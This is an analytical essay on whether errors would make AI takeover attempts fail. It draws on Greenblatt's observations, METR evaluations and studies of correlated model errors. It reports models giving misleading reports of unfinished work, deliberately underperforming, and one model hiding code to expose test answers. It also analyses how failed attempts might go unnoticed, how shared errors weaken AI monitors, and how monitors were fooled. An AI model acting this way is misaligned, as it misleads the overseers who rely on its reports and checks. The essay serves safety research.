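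The author expects lost information to explain most inconsistent errors on long tasks but has not run these tests. Anthropic came close to running the first test when it replayed the PyPI incident and found that a reminder to Mythos 5 soon lost much of its effect. A system carrying out a takeover plan could lose track of its own precautions in the same way, unless it kept reminding itself of them.

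### Poor elicitation and low effort

A system may also fail because its users haven't found the prompts, tools or training that bring out its best performance. The gap between its usual and best performance is called an elicitation gap. Ryan Greenblatt described a large one in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave the models very large tasks and let them work unsupervised. They stopped early, skipped the harder parts, and wrote reports that made unfinished work look complete.

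In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. Existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model made this sound like a deliberate way to keep the old code working. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

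Another time, models built a set of questions that should have required several steps of reasoning, but the questions already contained one of the intermediate answers. A model showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem, then immediately identified the flaw when he asked whether it noticed any issues. In both cases, the model could recognise the error but did not report it until asked.

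Greenblatt tried several ways to get complete work from the models. Instructions to be thorough often failed. He then added a checklist and let a model stop only after it had written that every item was complete, but sometimes it wrote this when it was false. Dividing the work into smaller tasks and having other models review it helped more. His methods resolved roughly 80% of one problem he had targeted and 50% of another, but he had to design them himself. A system planning a takeover would have to diagnose its own recurring failures to get the same improvement.

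He calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks training is its main cause. If a grader can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally, and work that only looks good usually takes less effort. This suggests that the errors could disappear when a system pursued an aim of its own, because a convincing report that it had copied itself to another computer would be useless to it if no copy existed.

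But Greenblatt suspects that these models act mostly from habits, not from a deliberate plan to impress a grader. Habits may persist after the reason for them is gone. They could also do more damage when many copies work together. In his experience, models reviewing other models' work sometimes accepted misleading reports, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. A system coordinating a takeover might similarly act on a copy's false report that a task was complete.

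In a comment on the essay, Dai distinguishes AI systems that don't try hard to solve a problem from those that try and make innocent mistakes. He worries that in AI safety research, innocent mistakes may be harder to notice because the results look good to the system as well as to humans. Such mistakes would be more likely to carry over to a takeover plan than errors caused by low effort, because trying harder doesn't help a system that can't tell its plan is bad.

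Greenblatt's evidence comes from one person's unusually demanding work, without controlled comparisons. Both models are also now well behind the best ones. He gave a 70% chance that these problems would become much smaller within a year on comparable work, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he expected similar problems to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

### Would sloppiness ruin a takeover?

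A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argued that such behaviour would ruin a takeover attempt. Any AI takeover would require a large conspiracy among AI agents, and the commenter knew of no successful conspiracy with such careless members. In software, a program can often check whether the work is right, but most real-world work is much harder to check. The commenter doubted that a "conspiracy of lazy minions" could succeed if its members faked their work whenever they could.

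Greenblatt replied that he was concerned about systems far more capable than today's. AI systems already try extremely hard at difficult tasks that are fairly easy to check, even if their aim is to make their performance look good. Future systems might pursue a similar aim over much longer periods and take control because that was the surest way to get what they wanted. He could easily imagine a takeover if AI systems ran everything, each wanted control, and humans barely understood what was happening.

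The reader objected that this answer depended entirely on the words "sufficiently capable". By default, the reader expected large differences between a system's abilities to persist, so a system could become far better at work that is easy to check and still be careless elsewhere. The reader compared this to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, who sustained a complex deception for years but eventually failed because the product never worked. The reader asked why sloppiness that would spoil future AI safety research would not also spoil any sufficiently complex takeover plan, and added that AI systems would not be running everything in the first place if they stayed worse than humans at many hard-to-check tasks.

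Greenblatt said the answer depends on whether the sloppiness comes from incompetence or from misalignment, where the system could do a good job but is trying to do something else. He thought present systems were somewhere in between. The systems that worried him could run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army much stronger than the conventional militaries of early 2026. They would not be sloppy in that work, and would deceive others only when it served their aims. They might still produce poor safety research, because it is much easier for people to see whether an army works than to judge a conceptual argument.

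He added that developers might be able to train some of the AI systems to report a conspiracy, but that those systems might then raise many false alarms that humans could not resolve.

The reader did not accept that incompetence and misalignment were separate. AI systems might one day surpass humans at hard-to-check work, but by then they would no longer have this problem. Until then, they probably could not run even basic military procurement on their own, let alone equip a robot army. Procurement involves many hard-to-check judgements, other AI systems might try to cheat them, and a member of the conspiracy might steal the money and leave.

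Procurement is a good test of Greenblatt's example. People can see whether a finished army works, but the system has to choose suppliers, judge their promises and pay them long before then. A defective part might not fail until combat. So the army's final success would do little to help the system make these decisions. Vending-Bench 2 includes a very small version of this work. The best models find honest suppliers and negotiate good prices, but the simulation doesn't include anyone trying to sabotage an army.

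Greenblatt is right that a system able to equip an army could not be very sloppy at procurement. But this follows from how he describes the system and doesn't show that such a system will exist. Current errors are some evidence about how far away it is. The reader concedes that future systems may overcome the problem. If they do, sloppiness would only delay the danger, and the systems that could attempt a takeover would no longer make these errors.

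How long the delay lasts depends partly on whether developers can train systems on results that take months to appear. Another reader of the essay noted that a new strategic memo is hard to judge, but that judging it is much easier six months later, when its predictions have proved right or wrong. Greenblatt thinks companies are fairly likely to train models on real use, partly to make the models less sloppy. If this improved the models' judgement over long projects, procurement would become less of an obstacle. He warns that such training could also teach them to pursue their aims over longer periods and to tamper with the results that determine their rewards.

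### Deliberate underperformance

If a system fails on purpose, its observed errors don't show how much it can do. A system that fails 60% of a set of tasks might have a true failure rate anywhere from 0% to 60%. In experiments, models have shown that they can deliberately score below their ability, for example when a prompt suggests that a high score will lead to restrictions. Recent models also often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. That suspicion gives a model an opportunity to hold back, though it doesn't mean that the model is doing so.

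An employee of an AI company argued in the comments on Greenblatt's essay that current systems do not strategically subvert their training or pre-release audits, and generally admit mistakes when asked. The examples of unfinished work fit this view, since a model concealing its ability to find a flaw would presumably not have pointed the flaw out when first asked. But the reassuring inference is mostly about future systems, and a future system planning a takeover would have a strong reason to look incompetent.

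If a system might underperform deliberately, its failures are less informative than its successes. It may fail to break into a network on purpose, but a break-in that testers have properly checked shows that it has the ability.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could change one condition at a time and see which errors disappear. The table below shows the result each cause would usually produce. "Added incentives" means giving the system a reason to do better, for instance by scoring the finished work instead of the system's report on it.

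| Cause of the errors | Repeated runs | Added incentives | A little training on good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | the same failures recur | little change | little change |
| Quirk of format | failures recur until the format changes | little change | improvement mostly in that format |
| Noise | failures vary, and averaging helps | little change | small improvement |
| Poor elicitation | failures may recur or vary | some improvement | large improvement |
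| Low effort | the same shortcuts often recur | large improvement | large improvement |
| Deliberate underperformance | whatever pattern the system chooses | depends on the system's aim | improvement, unless the system resists |

Repeated runs alone can't identify the cause of an error. A system might miss the same flaw 30 times because it can't detect it or because it never checks. To find out which, researchers could ask the system directly whether anything is wrong, as Greenblatt did. If it finds the flaw immediately, it already had the ability to detect it but wasn't using it.

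Adding incentives can also mislead researchers. A system with a habit of looking successful might write a more impressive report when the stakes are higher, so researchers have to measure the work itself. The incentive also has to matter to the system. A system that underperforms to avoid restrictions might do even worse if testers told it that the results were especially important.

Further training is a stronger test, because a few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult ability from nothing. If 20 examples greatly improve performance on different tasks of the same kind, the system probably had most of the ability already. If they don't, the ability may be missing, or the examples may have been poor. A system that was deliberately underperforming might also copy the examples and still fail on other tasks.

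All of these experiments need tasks with a known standard of success, which hard-to-check work lacks. Researchers could partly solve this by planting a known problem in realistic work. In a procurement exercise, they could include a supplier whose documents contradict one another, run the exercise many times, and then repeat it with the system's payment depending on whether the goods work. If the system hired the supplier in every run of the first version but rejected it in the second, low effort would be a likely cause. In a takeover attempt, the success of the plan would itself be an incentive to make the effort.

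## How many errors could a takeover attempt survive?

Whether a takeover attempt would fail depends on the system's error rate but also heavily on what happens after an error, so even a perfect forecast of that rate would not be enough to predict the outcome. The system can try again if nobody notices a failed attempt, but it may never get another chance if somebody does.

### Repeated attempts

Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and u the chance that a failed attempt goes unnoticed. A system that keeps trying until it succeeds or someone notices a failure has this chance of eventual success:

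P = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − u))

The first attempt succeeds with probability s. It fails unnoticed with probability (1 − s)u, and the system is then back where it started, with the same chance P of eventually succeeding. So P = s + (1 − s)uP, and solving for P gives the formula.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All failures noticed | 90% unnoticed | 99% unnoticed | 99.9% unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
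| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

A system that fails at 99% of its attempts can still have an even chance of eventually succeeding if only one failure in a hundred attracts attention. Making each failure ten times less likely to attract attention helps the system about as much as making each attempt ten times more likely to succeed.

The formula assumes that the system can make unlimited attempts, that neither side learns anything between them, and that the first noticed failure stops the system for good. With s at 1% and u at 99%, a limit of ten attempts would cut the system's chance of winning from 50% to 9%. Learning could raise or lower that chance, since the system might work out why it failed, while humans might improve their security for unrelated reasons. Humans also may not act on every failure they notice. If only one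 noticed failure in ten led them to stop the system, a u of 90% would have the same effect as a u of 99%, and a system with a 1% chance of success per attempt would again have about a 50% chance of winning.

The failures also have to be random. If there is a 1% chance that the system's approach always works and a 99% chance that it never works, retrying doesn't help, and P stays at 1% no matter how well the system hides.

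Nobody knows s or u for a takeover plan, and u must vary greatly between steps, since a small preparatory step can fail unnoticed but an open attack can't. The formula therefore suits the early parts of a plan better than the final part.

### Would flawed systems attack too soon?

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), titotal, the physicist who gave the Bobby Fischer example, argues that errors would protect humans because the most overconfident system would attack first. The title refers to a video game player who charges into a fight while his teammates are still planning and gets them all killed.

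The argument rests on a simple simulation in which a thousand hostile AI systems each estimate how many years they must prepare to have a good chance of winning. Their estimates average ten years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of two years. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after about four years. That attack would probably fail and alert everyone to the other 999 systems.

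The result holds with far fewer than a thousand systems. Half of the estimates are too low, so the chance that at least one system attacks early is about 99.9% with ten systems and 87.5% with three.

But the simulation treats the systems' misjudgements as independent, whereas copies of one model would probably make nearly the same estimate. If 90% of the variance came from errors that all thousand systems shared, the first attack would come after about eight years on average. It would be much less premature, and so more likely to succeed.

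The pace of progress also affects whether the first attack comes too early. When titotal simulated systems released over five years, with the preparation they needed falling from ten years to one, the first attack typically came more than seven years too early. When developers released systems over 50 years and the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one, accurate later systems overtook the early ones and attacked first. This happens only if the early systems' estimates of their preparation time, though too optimistic, are still longer than the wait for a far better system. titotal considers that unlikely, but sudden gains like the one on Zero Energy could make the wait short.

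titotal had earlier described two thresholds, one for escaping and attacking and a much higher one for winning, and expected many systems to fall between them. A reader replied that the gap might be narrow, since Go programs took only months to go from beating good players to beating the best. The reader added that even psychopaths usually wait until they expect to get away with a crime. titotal answered that a takeover would be less like Go than like driving, where rare events have held back self-driving cars for years.

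A cautious system might wait. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in two years. It does better by waiting if it has more than a 17% chance of lasting those two years without humans discovering it, a rival defeating it or its developer replacing it. Developers now replace their best models within months, which gives a system a reason to act early. A system that expected its successor to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

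### Do AI systems know what they can't do?

Some evidence comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They later excluded 13 that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of settling each of the remaining 87, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

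The model was much better at judging which problems were easier than at estimating its chance of solving them. It solved three of the eight problems to which it gave an 80–89% chance, but only two of the 42 to which it gave less than 60%. A system with this weakness could pick the best of several takeover plans and still badly misjudge whether that plan was good enough.

How the model chose the problems may have worsened its overconfidence. Anyone who picks the most promising of many uncertain options will pick some that only look promising. A system choosing a takeover plan would face the same difficulty, and the more plans it considered, the more likely it would be to find one whose flaws it had missed.

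Such misjudgements can persist after an agent finishes a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had completed their tasks predicted a 77% success rate, but the actual rate was 22%.

The models faced no penalty for overconfidence in those tests. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, added a penalty for failure by offering each model nine coding contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, a model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do any one of them.

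Every model overestimated its chances of success, but some became more cautious. After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. In a separate experiment with longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

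Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence limits several kinds of risk from the systems they tested, but that calibration could improve rapidly. Those systems are now old. Sonnet 3.5 became cautious because it could see which contracts it had failed. A system planning a takeover would have no earlier takeovers to learn from, though it could still learn from smaller failures that nobody else noticed.

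### Would humans act on a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect failed attempts to be much less useful as warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill every human "is not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes". Any visible failure would come from a much weaker system, and humans might not connect it with the danger from a stronger one. For example, if a person had misused the weaker system, developers might conclude they should hurry to build better AI for defence.

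The claim about clumsy mistakes is partly true by definition, since a system that could reliably win would not make many ruinous errors. But some systems may have a 10% or 50% chance of winning, and these would often fail if they tried. How many such systems appear depends on how quickly capabilities pass through that range. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, which they think humans could not defeat once it existed. titotal thinks progress is very unlikely to be fast enough to skip the intermediate systems entirely.

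Even a clear warning helps only if people can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer merely retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare.

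After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic went further and looked for the cause. It concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and recklessness, but that is much less specific than finding a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and it gives engineers less to repair.

The two sides also disagree about how strongly people react to disasters. titotal points out that the September 11 attacks led to decades of airport security and that Chernobyl held back nuclear power for as long. *Will there be warning shots?* cites COVID, which drew attention to possible laboratory leaks but did not stop the riskiest research on viruses. It also cites September 11, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. On that evidence, a shock can produce an enormous response, but the response depends heavily on plans people already had.

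One reader of titotal's work questioned whether a failed attack by a weak system would give humans a useful warning. The reader argued that a weak system would rush to attack only if it expected stronger ones soon. Humans would have little time to use the warning if those stronger systems were hostile, and would be fairly safe without it if they were friendly. But a failed attack could change which systems developers build next. titotal expects a serious attack to bring more regulation, monitoring and safety research, making later systems safer and more closely guarded. This would protect humans only if the defences improved faster than the attackers' capabilities.

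### Why many copies help less than they seem to

If each of a thousand copies of a system had an independent 1% chance of taking control, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But each copy could also expose the others. The repeated-attempts formula already allows unlimited attempts, so using more copies only brings the outcome sooner, unless they all act before humans can respond. The copies' chances are also unlikely to be independent, because copies that share a mistaken belief about human defences could all fail together.

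Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of results, from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The paper also found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

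Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. Similarity rose with accuracy even between models from different developers.

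Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, where many models may choose the same tempting wrong answer. This could make the models look more similar than they would be in open-ended work. But multiple choice can also hide shared weaknesses, because with enough models at least one is likely to guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the options from a set of hard science questions, and all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them.

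Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. A few faulty problems would change that count noticeably. If a takeover plan required solving a problem like these, adding more models would not solve it.

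Copies could also review one another's plans, but similar reviewers add little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is φ:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of statements relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a million models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. People often disagree about these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" are debatable. Copies of a single model would presumably share even more errors than these nine did.

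Correlated errors weaken human defences as well, because developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models miss the same error:

chance that both miss it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose a system misses 10% of the mistakes that could give its plan away, and a monitor misses 5%. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of the mistakes get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, about 2.5% do. The monitor then misses a quarter of the mistakes the system missed, instead of a twentieth, which raises the chance that a failed attempt goes unnoticed.

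Using a monitor from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using their internal activity to read whether they judged claims to be true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. It would often be better to choose a more accurate monitor than one that differs more from the model it monitors.

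Goel and colleagues found that when models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A monitor might also be too lenient towards a system that makes the same kinds of mistakes. Shared errors could make a takeover plan worse but also make its failures harder to detect, and no one has measured which effect would be larger.

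### Sudden and gradual takeovers

One serious error at the decisive moment may be enough to defeat a system attempting a sudden takeover. In a gradual takeover, most errors might lose the system only some money or trust, which it could regain. The system can therefore still advance after errors it never repairs, as well as after those it repairs within a single run.

Suppose a system needs to gain 1,000 steps of influence and would be shut down if it fell ten steps below its starting point. Each success moves it forward one step, and each failure moves it back one. With a 60% success rate, the system has about a 98% chance of reaching its goal, despite making about 2,000 errors on the way. If the plan required 1,000 successes in a row, the same system would have essentially no chance.

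The result depends heavily on the balance of gains and losses. At a 50% success rate, the chance of reaching the goal falls to about 1%. The result also depends on how often an error ends the attempt. If one error in a thousand revealed the system's aim and led humans to shut it down, the chance of reaching the goal would fall from 98% to about 13%.

Real losses would not be so regular. People may forgive a hundred small mistakes and then replace a system over the next one, as a company might after a bad quarter. So a gradual plan can end for commercial reasons, without anyone suspecting a takeover. A gradual plan also gives investigators more time to find a pattern in mistakes that look harmless one at a time.

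A gradual takeover plan may contain no single failure alarming enough to provoke a response. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to AI escape attempts, so that each slightly more competent one seems familiar. People could also get used to mistakes by AI systems they have willingly given authority. If an AI system makes expensive mistakes while running part of a company, the company's owners may add a safeguard and leave it in charge.

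## How do evaluators infer danger from ordinary tasks, and has the method held up?

Nobody can run a takeover attempt to see how many errors it could tolerate, so the organisations that assess AI systems infer the danger from how models perform on ordinary tasks. In 2025 they usually argued that a model that often fails at software projects lasting a few hours can't yet do anything as demanding as surviving outside its developer's control. As far as anyone knows, that conclusion was right at the time. But the argument depended on knowing how long a project models could handle, and by mid-2026 METR could no longer measure that reliably.

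### METR's argument about GPT-5

METR assessed GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's system card, which the company published with the model, lists METR's four tentative conclusions:

- GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to sabotage AI development.
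- It was unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, which means getting and keeping the resources to run independently of humans.
- All this would probably stay true after one more improvement as large as the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

METR treats the tenfold speed-up and rogue replication as precursors of a takeover. If AI systems can do neither, it thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low, though it allows that there may be other paths. In a November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained what each precursor would require. For a tenfold speed-up, a researcher would have to finish the same work in a tenth of the time. Checking and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a model would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. For rogue replication, a system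 would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators were looking for it.

GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. It also failed every attempt at at least seven tasks, and METR was confident that these failures came from a lack of ability and not from faulty tasks. METR considered this level of ability far from sufficient for any of the dangers it had named. Another increase of the same proportion would have brought the horizon to about three and a half hours.

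That margin did not last long. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. METR had defined the margin as an amount of improvement, regardless of how long it took. In its November report, METR switched to a fixed period of six months.

The argument also requires GPT-5's failures to be genuine. At METR's request, OpenAI assured it that the model had not been trained in a way that would encourage it to hide information, that OpenAI had no reason to expect a jump in the model's ability to deceive evaluators, and that OpenAI knew of no results contradicting METR's. METR also had another AI model review 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. But METR's staff found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach, and in one run it named the exact METR task.

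METR concluded that a capable enough model could fake poor results, but that GPT-5 would have needed an unlikely leap in ability to do so undetected. The argument starts from earlier, weaker models and assumes steady progress since then, so it doesn't have to assume that GPT-5's ability was limited to show that GPT-5 wasn't hiding its ability. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February warned that capable models might moderate their performance on evaluations.

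### What an upper bound assumes

METR's reasoning is meant to set an upper limit on a model's ability. The reasoning is that if a model usually fails at a three-hour software project, it will do even worse at a plan that is longer, messier and opposed by people. This follows only if the plan needs the same abilities as the project, at a higher level. A pocket calculator, for example, fails every reading test for six-year-olds but can multiply large numbers faster than any adult.

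AI systems are jagged in a similar way, so failure at one kind of work does not by itself limit what they can do at another. The bound can still hold if the plan has at least one part that resembles the tested work, is harder than the test, and can't be avoided. A plan can't succeed more often than its least likely necessary part:

P(plan succeeds) ≤ smallest P(necessary part succeeds)

If a plan requires a large software project that the system completes 5% of the time, the plan succeeds at most 5% of the time, however persuasive the system is. That limit no longer applies if the system can pay a human programmer to do the project.

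METR's bound is therefore strongest for AI research, which always involves a lot of software engineering. It is weaker for rogue replication, where the hardest part may be getting past a fraud team, and weaker still for takeover plans in general. METR's partial answer is that agents tend to do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. In November it noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems were making catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. If AI systems are strongest at software, their ability in other fields should fall below any limit on their software ability. This reasoning generalises from the fields people have compared, and it could fail if AI systems were unusually strong in even one untested field.

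A system can also succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon, though less than half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The curve through those two points gives it about a 16% chance on a 20-hour task. The model and an early version of it failed all ten attempts at two projects of more than 20 hours, but ten attempts are too few to rule out a 16% success rate. That rate would matter if the system could try again unnoticed.

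### Forecasting the limit

Because models can be dangerous before their release, METR also estimated an upper bound on the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It resampled its past results many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and a range of plausible horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then projected each combination forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally good model 60 days before the release, and took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. This was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the horizon METR had just measured. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either precursor.

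The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also went beyond what METR had shown it could measure. METR combined the best agent's result on each task into a single imaginary agent to see how high a score the tasks allowed. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. If a real model had reached 20 hours, METR might not have been able to detect it with these tasks.

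METR gave examples of projects longer than 20 hours that models would probably still fail at least half the time, including rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents doing tasks that would take people weeks, in which they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR doesn't give a success rate for these tasks, and not all the agents were OpenAI's. Still, the 20-hour limit was probably too low for this kind of work, where an agent can easily check its progress.

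Ajeya Cotra, who described one of the takeover scenarios above and now works at METR, had a similar experience. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast she made on January 14. The best horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

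In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. On March 5, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of their 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

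The Opus 4.6 result was less surprising than it seemed. The 131-day doubling time METR published in late January would take a five-hour horizon to about seven and a half hours in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR later estimated Opus 4.6's horizon on private tasks alone at 7 hours 11 minutes, very close to that trend. The same doubling time would give about 40 hours by the end of 2026, so the main problem with Cotra's January forecast was its reliance on the slower long-run trend. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, reported in November as a working week, is close to 40 hours, well above her January median and well below her March guess.

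Cotra also questions whether a horizon limits long projects at all. Several people can't usefully split up fixing one bug, but a month-long project divides fairly easily, and one that takes years nearly always should be divided. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some might manage a longer project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on work of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent it does work, failing at long tasks is weaker evidence that a system would fail at a long plan.

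### Does the gap between tests and real work provide a safety margin?

METR's November argument relied partly on benchmarks overstating what agents can do in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also gave an agent a few of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review.

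The trial used tools from early 2025. By February 2026, METR thought newer tools did speed developers up, probably by more than its follow-up study showed. Some developers had declined to take part, or had kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work faster.

These results fit Cotra's experience, since scores can rise faster than expected while practical work lags behind. But a steady lag only delays the danger. At METR's latest doubling rate, a tenfold gap delays it by about a year.

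Some of the lag may also be irrelevant to a takeover plan. A reviewer can reject a working program because other people would find it hard to maintain, but a system writing a tool that it alone will use, and only once, wouldn't need maintainable code. Poor judgement about people or opponents would matter much more.

### What replaced the time horizon in 2026

By the time METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended mainly on what counted as a success. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

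| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol would not fully automate AI research. The trend is weak evidence for this, because you can't tell from a trend whether a new model has departed from it. METR originally measured each model's horizon partly to check for such departures.

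Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring software skill. But getting around restrictions is one of the abilities relevant to a takeover plan, and a model that extracts a hidden answer has shown some of that ability.

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR relied more on what had happened since a model's release. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

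In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

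Weeks of uneventful use are good evidence that a model doesn't cause disasters in ordinary work, but weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity to cause one. This evidence also comes too late to prevent harm before release. Developers' reports also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to July 15, and that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

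The largest change came in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether those agents could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR judged the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to break into METR's own infrastructure.

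METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling opponents than at work that is easy to check. METR still inferred this from tests, but the tests covered the abilities that would limit the plan, and the conclusion is about particular defences.

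Part of the reassurance comes from the models' need to reason in text that people can read. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a hostile model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most capable models at all four companies needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR expected them to have great difficulty defeating monitors. A model that could plan such an attack without writing out its reasoning would remove this protection, even if its scores on software tasks stayed the same.

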